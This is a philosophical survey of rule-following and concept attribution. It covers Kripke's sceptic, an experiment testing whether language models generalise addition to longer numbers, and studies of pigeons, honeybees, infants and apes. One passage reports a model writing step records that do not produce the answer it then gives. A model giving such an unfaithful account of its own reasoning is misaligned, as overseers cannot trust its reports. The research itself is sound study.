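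Wright admits that he is only describing the ordinary notion of intention, which might turn out to be incoherent. It remains puzzling how Jones can know, without effort or inference, about a state that has to fit what he does in situations he has never considered. Wright later proposed, roughly, that in normal conditions a person's sincere judgment about what he intends helps determine what he intends, which would explain why the two agree. But such a judgment already has content, and the proposal cannot explain that content without circularity.

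Davidson wrote about first-person authority in the same year, starting from the hearer. Smith has to work out what Jones's words mean from what Jones says and does, and he may get it wrong. Jones does not have to interpret himself this way. To interpret Jones at all, Smith must also presume that Jones mostly knows what he means, because otherwise there would be no correct interpretation for Smith to find.

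This explains the asymmetry well, but it credits Jones with little knowledge of what he means. Jones would be right to say "By 'plus' I mean plus", but so would a man who had always quadded, since "plus" would mean quus both times he said it. Wright credits Jones with more, a general intention about which answers to give, but leaves that intention unexplained. On either account, Smith couldn't tell an adder from a quadder just by asking them what they mean by "plus". He would have to set them some sums, and the same would go for a language model that described its own rule.

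Jones's authority over what he means has limits. Wright makes exceptions for lies and slips of the tongue. More importantly, Jones's authority doesn't extend to how well he adds. Many people have said "Now I've got it!" in a mathematics lesson and then got the next problem wrong.

Suppose Jones says that he means addition but answers 5 to 68 + 57. If he looks again and says "Sorry, 125", Smith can treat the 5 as a slip. If he stands by it, also answers 5 to 70 + 60, and doesn't see how counting marbles is relevant, Smith should stop accepting his claim that he means addition, even if he is sincere. The authority of Burge's patient was limited in a similar way. He could say, without needing evidence, that he believed he had arthritis in his thigh, but he had to ask a doctor what arthritis was.

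### Does Jones need a community?

Many philosophers think Kripke overstated Smith's role. Blackburn points out that a community's dispositions are finite too. If Jones's answers fit both addition and some function like quus, then so do everybody's answers put together, and whatever seems right to everybody will be right. He also sees no reason why a man alone on an island could not check what he does today against the signs he used in the past.

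A defender of Kripke can reply that, on his view, agreement does not make an answer right but only entitles people to call it right. This is a fair reply, but it would require Kripke to give up his conclusion about solitary people. As Boghossian observes, a description of when we credit one another with meanings can show at most that our own language is shared, not that every possible language must be.

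Boghossian doubts that the description needs to mention a community. On his version, people may assert that Jones means addition if he has answered most of the questions so far with the sum. Kripke's defender will answer that Smith can apply this only by working out the sums himself, so he is still comparing Jones's answers with his own. In practice the two versions give the same results until Smith makes a mistake. Boghossian's then gives the simpler verdict that Jones was right and Smith's disagreement was no reason to doubt him, while on Kripke's we have to wait for a third person to correct Smith.

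Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker reject the problem altogether. They think a genuine sceptic would say that Jones means something but that we can never be certain what. Kripke's sceptic says that nobody means anything, which they consider self-refuting and absurd. This does not seem to undermine Kripke's argument, since he also thought the conclusion intolerable, and we still have to find the false step that leads to it. Their stronger objection is that a practice requires someone to do the same thing on many occasions, but does not require many people. A castaway who keeps a tally of his fish, and crosses out yesterday's total when he finds that he counted one twice, seems to be following a rule.

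John McDowell believes that the sceptic went wrong by assuming that to understand a rule is to interpret it, and that this assumption set off the regress. He emphasises Wittgenstein's remark that there is a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people exhibit it when they obey the rule or go against it. Someone who has grown up with signposts goes the way a signpost points because he has learned a custom, without first interpreting the signpost.

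This explains why Jones can stop giving rules for his rules. A sceptic could still ask why what Jones learned was addition and not quaddition. McDowell thinks we can say that his teachers taught him to add, and that we need no other kind of fact to support this. That will disappoint anyone who hoped to explain meaning in terms of something else, but Boghossian points out that the sceptic has never proved that we could not know such basic facts about meaning.

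Wright makes what may be the most damaging objection to the sceptical solution. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. If there are no facts about meaning, there seem to be no facts about whether any sentence is true, including Kripke's own sentences about when people may say that Jones means addition. Miller notes that Kripke's Wittgenstein gave up truth conditions for all sentences, and so did not expect the problem to be limited to talk about meaning. But this does not make it easier to say what status the theory itself has.

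The sceptical solution therefore faces serious problems as a theory of meaning. It works much better as a description of how people judge one another, because Smith would judge Jones by his answers whether or not some deeper fact lay behind them.

### Language models and longer sums

A language model also learns from finitely many examples, and some writers have drawn on Kripke to argue against crediting models with rules. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. On this view, following a rule involves belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. If so, no test score could show that a machine was adding. But this view relies on the communal reading of Wittgenstein, which Blackburn, Baker and Hacker reject. Machines may also belong to such a practice, since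 people correct chatbots every day.

In one experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained six small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to add numbers up to a certain length, and then gave them longer numbers. The rule for adding does not change when the numbers get longer, so a model that had learned it should not suddenly fail.

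The models did fail suddenly. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums of that size right. Its accuracy fell to 13.6% when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and to 2.3% when they were three or four digits longer. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on up to 15 digits, went from 94.4% to 0.1% and then to zero. Qwen3-0.6B got none of the longest sums right after ordinary training, but got 34.2% right when the researchers also gave it a way of marking which digits belong in the same column. The marks didn't include instructions for adding or carrying.

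Barman and colleagues also put the rule in the prompt for larger models that they had not trained for the task. The prompt told the model to add the last digit of each number and any carry, write down the result, remove those digits and repeat, recording every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right this way, but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. The rule did help Qwen3-32B with long numbers. Without it, the model got 26% of 35-digit sums right when asked only for the answer, and 14% when asked to reason step by step in its own way. The other models almost always did worse with the rule than with the better of those two prompts.

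The recorded steps are more informative than the scores. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. Given 55,900 + 40,560, the model wrote a zero for every digit of the result and finished with a record that would have yielded 100,000. It then gave the right answer, 96,460, so it did not get that answer by following the steps it wrote down.

Models could also produce a correct rule and then fail to apply it. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 word problems. It then used the formula to solve a matching problem correctly in 181 of those cases, but in only 90 when the numbers ran to 13 digits.

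The experiments test a more ordinary rival explanation than quus, that a model has learned patterns which hold only for numbers of familiar length. For the small models trained on sums, the sudden collapse is good evidence of this. It doesn't show that the models mean quus. Kripke's sceptic would doubt that a model meant addition even if it could add million-digit numbers, just as he doubts that Jones does.

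The scores are not conclusive, partly because a model has to represent a long number before it can add it, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the two difficulties. Wright (2012) distinguishes asking which rule someone has been following from asking what the rule he grasps requires in a given case. Jones might grasp addition and still make a mistake in a 35-digit sum. The scores cannot distinguish him from a quadder because they count an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure, whereas Smith would care a great deal whether Jones had said 115 or 5.

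The steps are closer to what Smith would look for. Qwen3-32B nearly always removed the right digits, but unlike an adder who sometimes slips, it got the new carry right only about half the time, no more often than if it had written the same carry at every step.

The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode for these tests, so we cannot tell from the results how Qwen3-32B would do if it could reason first. We can tell even less about the strongest current models, which the study did not include. The researchers also did not point out a mistake to a model and see what it did next, which is how Smith found out whether Jones's 5 was a slip.

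## Pigeons and honeybees that sort things into categories

When Jones gave a strange answer, Smith could ask him to look again. Experimenters can't ask a pigeon to do that, so they have to use food and carefully chosen pictures to find out what an animal is sorting by.

### Photographs of people and trees

In 1964 the Harvard psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could tell photographs containing people from similar photographs without people. *Conceptualization in pigeons* (2016) describes the training, in which a pigeon got food for pecking at a small screen when the picture on it contained at least one person, and no food for pecking at other pictures. The birds learned this readily, although the photographs were numerous and varied. They then made the same distinction among photographs they had never seen.

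Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended the method to trees, water and one particular person. Some of the tree pictures showed only part of a tree, or a tree far away, and some of those without trees showed celery or a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons still pecked differently at pictures with and without trees. No simple visual feature was common to all the trees, so the researchers suggested that the birds relied on a family resemblance, Wittgenstein's term for overlapping similarities in a group whose members need not all share any one feature.

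The pigeons' success with new photographs shows that they had not just memorised the old ones, but they might have learned only what trees look like. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, compare the pigeons with a person who has learned to pick out distributors from other car engine parts by their shape. If he has no idea what a distributor does, we would not say that he has the concept of one, because he can recognise a distributor without recognising it *as* a distributor. The imaginary hatchery worker who sorts chicks by the shape of a bump is in the same position.

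Allen and Hauser leave open whether pigeons have concepts. They set aside concepts such as red and square, which are closer to perception. For a concept like tree, they require a representation separate from the features by which the animal recognises trees, and the pigeons' pecking is not evidence of one. Herrnstein and colleagues used "concepts" in their title but otherwise wrote of the pigeons' "categories", though many who cited them were less careful about the distinction.

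### Do honeybees count?

Recognising sameness is a harder test than recognising trees, because one matching pair need not look like another. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee saw a colour at the entrance and found sugar in the arm marked with the same colour. Bees that had learned this went on to match striped patterns, and bees that had learned to match smells went on to match colours. Others learned to choose the arm that did not match the entrance. A preference for particular colours or smells cannot explain these results. But a bee might simply approach or avoid whatever seems familiar from a moment ago, which would not require it to think of two things as the same.

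The work on number has been more controversial. Pahl, Si and Zhang (2013), in *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, observed that insects generally failed with numbers above four. But bees applied what they had learned to new objects and even new numbers, which the three reviewers took as a strong sign of a real but limited ability. In 2018, Scarlett Howard and colleagues reported that honeybees trained to choose the card with fewer shapes treated an empty card as having the fewest, as if they understood zero. Bees in the group's number tests were right only about 60 to 65% of the time, according to ScienceAlert's *Bees actually can count, new study suggests*, but this was better than chance.

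MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, suspected that the bees had used something other than number. Howard's cards all had the same total area of black, but cards with more shapes had a greater total edge length (a correlation of .93) and a higher spatial frequency, which means more alternation between dark and light (.92). The convex hull, roughly the area inside a string pulled tight around all the shapes, also tended to be larger (.44).

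The researchers trained 20 honeybees on the same cards, which showed one to four shapes. Half the bees found sugar water on the cards with more shapes and bitter quinine on the others, and half found the reverse. Once a bee had made eight correct choices out of ten, which took 41 choices on average, the researchers tested it without rewards on shapes it had not seen in training. The bees followed the rule 71.3% of the time, which on its own would have looked like another case of counting.

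In two further tests, however, most choices followed cues other than number. In the first, every card had two shapes, but half the cards had longer edges, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. A bee choosing by number should have had no preference, but about two thirds of the choices followed these other cues, with bees trained on "more" preferring the higher values and bees trained on "fewer" the lower. In the second, the cards with two shapes had higher values on these cues than the cards with three, and the bees followed number only 36.7% of the time.

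MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine simulated neurons that learned the task without any representation of number:

1. Seven neurons respond to spatial frequency. Each has a preferred level and responds less the further a card is from it.
2. An eighth neuron adds up their signals after multiplying each by a weight.
3. The ninth signals reward or punishment. When it is active, the weights change so that the eighth neuron responds more strongly to rewarded cards than to punished ones.
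4. Given two new cards, the model compares the eighth neuron's responses and picks the card with the stronger one.

The model extended "more" and "fewer" to new shapes and to numbers outside its training. It even put the empty card at the bottom of the scale, because that card has no edges and no alternation between dark and light.

This weakened the case for counting without showing that bees cannot count. Bees that learned an edge rule would have done as well in the first test as bees that learned the number rule, so success in that test is not evidence that they used number. An animal that uses another cue may still have the concept. MaBouDi and colleagues mention an experiment in which adult humans, who can certainly count, compared numbers of dots, and irrelevant visual cues explained half the variation in their behaviour.

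The original researchers, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), have since argued in *Stimuli that fit* that the earlier analysis left out the low spatial frequencies on which bee vision depends. When they recalculated the cards' properties as a bee would see them, spatial frequency no longer explained the bees' choices. In Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, Mirko Zanon says that what remains is "actual sensitivity to number". *A numerical bias in honeybees*, a recent preprint, also reports that number is more salient to bees than spatial or size cues.

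If Zanon and colleagues are right, the nine-neuron model is a poor model of a bee. But spatial frequency was only one of the cues in the control tests. Correcting the spatial frequency calculation does not by itself explain why MaBouDi's bees preferred two shapes with long edges to three with short ones, since the bees could have been using the edges to choose.

A better control would vary every cue independently of number within a single test. MaBouDi and others had done this with bumblebees, showing them ten cards at once. Two of the cards had the same number of shapes but different edge lengths, and the bees chose them equally often, so the bees were probably not using edge length. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* reports that the bees inspected the shapes one at a time, and that in fewer than 1% of inspections they went back to one they had already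 seen. This resembles counting, but a bee might instead go by how long the scanning takes.

The most convincing control would change the sense involved. Monkeys have matched the total of a series of shapes and tones to a picture with that many squares. A tone has no edges, so the monkeys cannot have been matching edge length. If bees trained to choose three shapes also chose three puffs of scent, and could not have relied on the scent's total duration or strength, there would be much better reason to credit them with a concept of number.

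### Morgan's canon

Some psychologists would have rejected counting as an explanation from the start because of Morgan's canon, a rule C. Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1894. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Under this rule, if a bee could be relying on edges, researchers should assume that it is until someone proves otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* sets out several objections to Morgan's canon. Nobody has a clear ranking of faculties from low to high. If the canon only means that simpler explanations are better, there are several kinds of simplicity, which often favour different explanations. Crediting a chimpanzee with understanding what others see may be simpler than giving it a separate learned rule for each experiment. Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that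 Morgan himself rejected simplicity as the test. He thought that higher faculties evolved from lower ones and were therefore rarer, which is a reason to expect lower ones more often but not to assume them in every case. Researchers also seldom apply the canon to people, even though people often act from habit and simple association too.

Morgan's canon was not much help with the bees. It would have favoured edge length over number before anyone had run the control tests, and whatever the results, it would still have favoured a simpler explanation over number as long as one remained. It is better to ask, as with Reber's letter strings, which rival explanations the evidence has ruled out. The philosopher Julian Reiss also gives weight to how plausible those rivals were. An experimenter who attributes a concept of number to a bee therefore has to rule out edge length because it is a plausible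 explanation, whether or not it is a "lower" one.

### Davidson's argument against animal belief

Better controls would not have satisfied Donald Davidson. He accepted that animals discriminate between things and learn from their mistakes, but he denied that a creature without language could believe anything at all. The argument, which Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, draws from several of Davidson's papers, goes roughly like this:

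1. To believe that a cat is in a tree, a dog must have the concepts of a cat and a tree, and telling cats from other things is not enough.
2. To have these concepts, it must have many other beliefs, for example that cats are alive and can climb.
3. To have any belief, it must have the concept of belief, because it must understand that a belief can be mistaken.
4. To have the concept of belief, it must have the idea of objective truth, which does not depend on what anyone believes.
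5. To have the idea of objective truth, it must have language.

The car distributors support the second half of step 1. The first half is more open to doubt, since José Bermúdez and others think that animals can have beliefs without concepts, perhaps by picturing how things are.

Step 2 is plausible if the other beliefs don't have to be ones we hold. Stephen Stich argued that a dog, Fido, cannot believe there is a bone in the backyard, because he knows nothing about houses or property lines. But Fido may have many expectations about the place where he digs, and we may just lack a word that fits them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, Jacob Beck thinks animal thoughts may have a picture-like format. The *Mona Lisa* has content even though nobody can translate it into English.

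The third step is the weakest. Davidson imagines believing that he has a coin in his pocket and being surprised to find that he has not. He realises that his earlier belief was false, so he must have the idea of a reality independent of it. This describes Davidson fairly, but surprise does not seem to require so much. If Fido digs for his bone and finds it gone, he may first represent the bone as there and then as not there, without having to think about the fact that he was wrong.

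Vervet monkeys may have beliefs without having the concept of belief. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other vervets climb trees when they hear the leopard call, look up and hide in bushes when they hear the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs and search the grass when they hear the snake call. Yet Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney found that a mother gives her young the same warning whether or not they have already seen the danger, which suggests that she does not take account of what they know. If she believes that there is a leopard nearby, step 3 is false.

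Davidson would reply that she does not believe this, and Parellada accepts that observations alone cannot refute him. But Davidson then needs a reason for step 3 that does not come from the experience of someone who can already talk.

Step 4 is safer. Thinking of something as a belief partly means thinking that it might be wrong, which requires some distinction between how things are and how someone takes them to be. A creature could draw that distinction without being able to define truth, as Ingrid did with the jar of coins.

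For step 5, Davidson relied on what he called triangulation, in which two people talk about the same thing, find that they disagree, and realise that at least one of them is mistaken. This explains well how conversation could give someone the idea of objective truth, but it does not prove that nothing else could. Kristin Andrews has also objected that requiring language for belief threatens to deny beliefs to people with severe language impairments. Bermúdez proposes a compromise in which only beliefs about beliefs require language. The pigeon might then have beliefs about trees even if Davidson is right about the last two steps.

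Neither the pigeon nor the bee has any concepts by Davidson's standard, and better photographs or cards could not change that. His standard is therefore of little use for learning how the two animals differ from each other or from an ant.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Colin Allen's proposal of 1999 offers speechless animals a test that some of them might pass. It is reasonable, he wrote, to credit an organism with a concept of X whenever it meets three conditions:

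1. It systematically discriminates some Xs from some things that are not X.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in doing so.
3. It can learn to discriminate better because it detects them.

Allen's argument depends mostly on the second condition. An animal that finds it has mistaken a bush for a leopard has to compare how the thing seemed with some other standard. Allen concludes that the animal must represent the world in a way that does not depend entirely on what it perceives at that moment, and he thinks such a representation deserves to be called a concept.

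He offered the conditions as evidence of having a concept, not as an account of what having a concept *is*. Blood on a man's socks, he says, may be a good reason to think he is a murderer, but being a murderer does not consist in having bloody socks. Someone can be a murderer with clean socks or get blood on his socks innocently.

Parellada objects to the comparison because we already know what murder is, independently of any socks, whereas we have no settled notion of an animal concept for which Allen's conditions could be evidence. Allen is proposing what an animal concept should be when he says that we may attribute one *whenever* an animal meets the conditions, and Parellada thinks Allen might as well call them sufficient.

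Parellada is right that Allen could not have chosen his conditions from observation alone. But people can have evidence for something before they know what it consists in. Doctors recognised malaria by its recurring fevers long before anyone knew that a parasite caused it. The fevers were only a sign of malaria, and doctors who relied on them were sometimes wrong. Calling Allen's conditions sufficient would rule out in advance that an animal could meet them in some way that has nothing to do with concepts.

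Allen's three conditions are only interesting if the animal finds its mistake for itself. In the honeybee experiment, a bee that landed on the wrong card tasted quinine, and over about 40 choices it got better at choosing. If tasting quinine counts as detecting an error, the bee meets all three conditions, and a network of nine neurons whose weights change after punishment very nearly meets them too. The pigeons would also qualify, because they got no food for pecking at the wrong picture. A bee that left a card before tasting anything would come closer to detecting its own error, though it might just have got a better view of the card.

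Vervets are better candidates. Young ones sometimes give the wrong alarm and improve as they grow up, and adults gradually stop responding to an individual that repeatedly gives false alarms. Achim Stephan thinks this behaviour meets Allen's conditions. But a young vervet might improve simply because adults react when it calls correctly, and Allen said researchers had not studied the second and third conditions thoroughly.

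### Would a monkey know that its infant was dead?

Allen and Hauser had already described two experiments that could test for a concept behind an animal's reactions. They chose the concept of death and began with a species that probably lacks it. Some ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, but they are responding to chemicals such as oleic acid, and they will also carry off a live ant daubed with the acid. People can make similar mistakes, for example about someone in a drugged sleep, but unlike the ants, they then become more careful about what they take as a sign of death.

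The first experiment uses vervet mothers, who recognise their own infants' distress calls. After an infant dies, the experimenters play a recording of its call from a hidden speaker. If the mother looks towards the speaker as usual, the experimenters learn nothing. If she begins to search, she may think the infant is nearby, or the call may simply have startled her. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters could compare a mother who saw a leopard take her infant with another female who only knows that it has disappeared.

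The most telling result would be if the mother did not respond to her infant's call at all. If she thought the infant was missing, she should search when she heard the call, so ignoring it would suggest that she knew the infant was gone for good. The call would be the same as when the infant was alive, and only what she had learned would be different. This result would need careful checking, because she might not have heard or recognised the call. If she stopped responding gradually, she might just have become used to calls that led to nothing.

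In the second experiment, researchers give one animal a drug that makes it unconscious and weakens its vital signs. Its companions treat it as dead, and then it wakes up. The researchers later drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions are more cautious about treating the drugged animal as dead both times, they have probably changed what they accept as evidence of death, especially if they still react normally when they have seen an animal killed. If they are cautious only about the first animal, they may have learned only that this one gets up again. Allen and Hauser presented both experiments as thought experiments, partly because killing or drugging animals raises ethical problems.

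A more humane version might help with the pigeons. Suppose a pigeon that had learned to peck at trees found that some familiar-looking trees were painted scenery that would not hold its weight. If it then became wary of similar pictures but accepted a strange-looking tree after seeing another bird perch on it, we would have some reason to think it represented trees as more than things with a certain look.

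### A parrot that says "red"

Like Sellars, Robert Brandom holds that having a concept requires drawing inferences with it, which Sellars's thermostat failed to do. His example is a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees a red thing. Unlike a person who says the same words, the parrot does not infer that a red thing is coloured and is not green, or that anything scarlet is red.

Real parrots can do more than this. Irene Pepperberg trained an African grey called Alex, who could look at a red block and a red key and answer the question "What's same?" with "color". Great apes seem to draw at least simple inferences. When they know that one of two containers has food in it and see that one is empty, they reach for the other without looking inside. An ape could meet the standard of acting on what follows from something being of a certain kind, but only speakers can meet Brandom's standard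 of giving and asking for reasons. The ape and the speaker do differ, but Brandom needs a further argument that this is the difference between lacking concepts and having them.

On either version, the pigeon has a weak case, because nothing in the reports suggests that it inferred anything from seeing a tree in a picture except that pecking would bring food. The honeybee has a slightly better case. In 2019 Howard and colleagues reported that bees could learn to add or subtract one, depending on the colour of the shapes, which looks a little like inferring one number from another. Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer replied that the tests were not demanding enough. As *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* explains, they wanted problems with the same result, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1, to compare the two operations fairly. Howard's group answered that it had used thousands of different patterns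 and controlled for several visual cues.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed another standard, the generality constraint. If you can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep, you must also be able to think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry. More generally, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a concept of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other thing *b* they can think about. A creature that could have only one of these thoughts would seem to be responding to a whole situation rather than combining separate concepts.

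Elisabeth Camp replies that an animal could recombine parts of its thoughts without thinking in anything like sentences. If a map shows a rival at the waterhole and a friend by the fig tree, its symbols can be rearranged to show the friend at the waterhole and the rival by the fig tree. She thinks that such maps or diagrams could explain what baboons know about each other's families and ranks. But a map cannot easily show that *every* fig tree has a rival beside it, or that some unspecified individual is at the waterhole, so an animal that thought in maps would have trouble thinking these things.

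Peter Carruthers thinks Evans asked for too much. In his view, a creature must be able to combine a concept with *some* of its others, but not all, and even insects can do this. Honeybees return to the hive and dance to indicate the direction and distance of nectar, water or a possible new nest. The same direction can go with different goals, and vice versa. This is better evidence of separate, reusable parts than anything the bees did with the cards, although it concerns places rather than numbers.

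Nobody seems to have tested pigeons in this way, but it would not be difficult. An experimenter could train one bird on trees and water separately, and then reward it only for pictures in which a tree stands beside water. If it learned the new rule much faster than a bird without that training, it would probably be combining two categories it already had, though those categories might still be based on how things look.

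## Infants and apes that seem to expect others to act on false beliefs

Beliefs cannot be seen, unlike the trees that pigeons see or the shapes that bees see. To have the concept of belief, a subject must think of someone as taking the world to be a certain way, and possibly being wrong. Bermúdez's compromise with Davidson, on which only beliefs about beliefs require language, implies that infants and apes cannot do this, but some psychologists think they have observed both doing it.

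In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to themselves and others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), three philosophers, Dennett among them, recommended testing whether chimpanzees attribute false beliefs. A chimpanzee who expects a man to look for a key where it really is may be relying only on her own knowledge of its location. In Dennett's version, the man leaves the key to a banana locker in box A, and "Sneaky Pete" moves it to box B while he isn't looking. If the chimpanzee still expects the man to look in box A, she must be relying on something other than the key's location.

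### Why three-year-olds give the wrong answer

The best-known false-belief test for children uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own box. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, four-year-olds typically say the basket and can explain why, while most three-year-olds say the box.

Three-year-olds may answer wrongly because they do not yet understand that a belief can be wrong, or because the task also requires them to follow a story, understand a question about it, and avoid naming the place where they know the marble to be. When an experimenter only wonders aloud where the character will look, most three-year-olds, and even some two-year-olds, look at the correct place. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that tasks like this, in which children only watch and react, demand very little of them and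 so may reveal abilities that the spoken task misses. If so, a wrong answer at three is weak evidence that the child lacks the concept, much as free report was a poor measure of what Reber's participants knew.

### Fifteen-month-olds and a toy watermelon

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, did away with the question altogether. They relied on infants' tendency to look longer at events they do not expect. Each of 56 infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then twice reach back into that box. Next, the infant saw one of four scenes:

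| What the actor saw | What happened out of her sight | Where she should think the toy is | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yellow box moved a little and went back | Nothing | Green box | Green box |
| The toy moved to the yellow box | Nothing | Yellow box | Yellow box |
| Nothing | The toy moved to the yellow box | Green box | Yellow box |
| The toy moved to the yellow box | The toy moved back to the green box | Yellow box | Green box |

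Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and paused. In all four conditions, infants looked reliably longer when she reached into the box she should have thought was empty. The results would have been reversed in the last two conditions if infants had expected her to reach for the toy's real location, and in the second and fourth if they had expected her to search where she had searched before.

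The design doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that infants expect anyone who has missed something to get it wrong. With only two boxes, the wrong box is always the one where the actor should think the toy is, so an infant who followed this rule would look longer in the same cases without any idea of what the actor believed. Powell and colleagues likewise warn that children could pass some of these tasks by tracking only whether a person knows something.

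### King Kong in the haystack

Apes had failed earlier false-belief tests, including several in which they had to choose food. For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues instead showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eye movements.

In the first film, King Kong (a person in an ape suit) hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks, and the man strikes that haystack with a stick. The apes saw this happen once with each haystack. In the test, the man watches King Kong hide and then goes indoors for his stick. King Kong switches haystacks, either before or after the man leaves, and then runs away. The man comes back and walks towards the middle of the two haystacks, and the film ends before he strikes.

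Of 40 apes, 30 looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of these looked first at the one where he would wrongly think King Kong was. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The result was clearer for a second film, in which King Kong stole a stone and hid it under a box, with 17 of 22 apes looking first at the expected place. Among the 29 apes who saw both films, the preference for the expected place was statistically significant.

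This was a better control than the one used with the infants. King Kong was in neither haystack, so an ape who merely expected an ignorant man to search in the wrong place would have had no reason to favour one haystack over the other.

However, the evidence is not very strong. When Krupenye and colleagues showed the same apes the first film again, the split was 19 to 12, which was not significant on its own. In another version, with King Kong as the protagonist, 28 of 41 apes looked at neither place, presumably because they were watching King Kong. The apes also did not reliably anticipate what the man would do in the practice scenes, when he knew where King Kong was. The researchers suggest that some apes were still getting used to the story. That is possible, but it would be odd if apes found the man easier to predict when he was mistaken.

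### Failed replications and ManyBabies 2

The ape films used the design of a 2007 study by Victoria Southgate and colleagues, in which two-year-olds seemed to look ahead to where a person with a false belief would go. Kampis and colleagues, who included some of the original researchers, repeated the study with 160 infants in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021). The infants did not reliably anticipate the person's action even in the practice trials, where nobody had a false belief. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method could not test for an understanding of false belief, and that their result was not evidence for or against infants having a theory of mind.

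In a 2018 review of 65 published and unpublished studies, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy found that failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones, whatever the method.

Supporters and critics of the early findings then set up ManyBabies 2, an international collaboration that fixed its main analyses in advance. Its first results appeared in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). The project began with the distinction between someone who knows where a thing is and someone who does not, which most psychologists consider easier to grasp than false belief. The study tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults across 47 laboratories. Zimmer, who helped lead the work, includes the full study in her dissertation.

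In the film, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through a forked tunnel, hides in a box at one exit, and then moves to a box at the other. The bear either watches the mouse change boxes or is away the whole time the mouse is hiding. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers record which exit the viewer looks at.

The adults did roughly what the researchers had predicted. By the study's statistical estimates, they spent about 58% of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and 38% when it did not. The toddlers looked at the exit more when the bear did not know (about 66%) than when it did (about 56%).

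Nobody knows why. The toddlers mostly watched the mouse, while the adults looked back and forth between the mouse and the bear, so the toddlers may have lost track of what the bear had seen. The toddlers may also have been confused because the absent bear's back was still visible. Or they may have expected the mouse to give itself away so that the game could continue. The researchers call these explanations speculation after the fact.

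The study does not refute the 2005 experiment, because it did not test for false belief and it measured where toddlers looked in advance, whereas Onishi and Baillargeon measured how long infants looked afterwards. But if over 500 toddlers do not show the expected difference between knowing and not knowing, we should be cautious about a finer distinction based on seven infants in each group. The adults' 38% suggests that they expected an ignorant bear to go to the wrong exit. The same simple rule, that an ignorant agent will get it wrong, could explain the infants' looking times in 2005, and it seems to come naturally even to people who have the concept of belief.

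### Lurz's recipe for a rival explanation

Even if every result had replicated, sceptics would have had a general way to explain them without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Robert Lurz set it out as a recipe, which Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, quotes and criticises. Applied to King Kong, it goes like this:

1. Start with the hypothesis that the subject attributes a mental state. The ape expects the man to strike the left haystack because he *believes* King Kong is there.
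2. Find the observable facts from which the ape must have worked this out. The man was facing the left haystack, with nothing in the way, when he last had King Kong in view.
3. Put those facts in place of the mental state. The ape expects the man to strike the left haystack because he was facing it, with nothing in the way, when he last had King Kong in view.

Both hypotheses predict the same first look. Apes cannot observe beliefs directly, so they must always have some observable evidence of what another individual believes, and step 2 will always have an answer. Researchers call this the logical problem. Krupenye and colleagues admit that an ape could pass any test of this kind with the rule that people search for things where they last *saw* them. Seeing is also a mental state, but a sceptic can apply the recipe again and replace "saw" with a clear line from the man's eyes to the haystack.

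### Goggles, bananas and a horse dressed as a cow

One solution is to give the subject a cue it has had no chance to connect with other individuals' behaviour. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an experiment from 1990 that shows how difficult this is. Chimpanzees learned to take advice about hidden food from a trainer who had been in the room when someone hid it, rather than from one who came in later. In the next stage both trainers were in the room, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees preferred the trainer without the bag, but in the first five they chose at random, so they had probably learned during the test that people with bags on their heads gave bad advice.

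Heyes proposed the goggles test to avoid this. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike from a distance except for the colour of their frames, and finds that she can see through the red pair, say, but not the blue. Then she meets someone wearing one of the pairs. She has never seen how anybody behaves in these goggles, so if she treats the person in blue as unable to see, she is apparently drawing on her own experience of not being able to see. Chimpanzees have since passed a similar test with coloured boxes, and ravens have passed one with peepholes.

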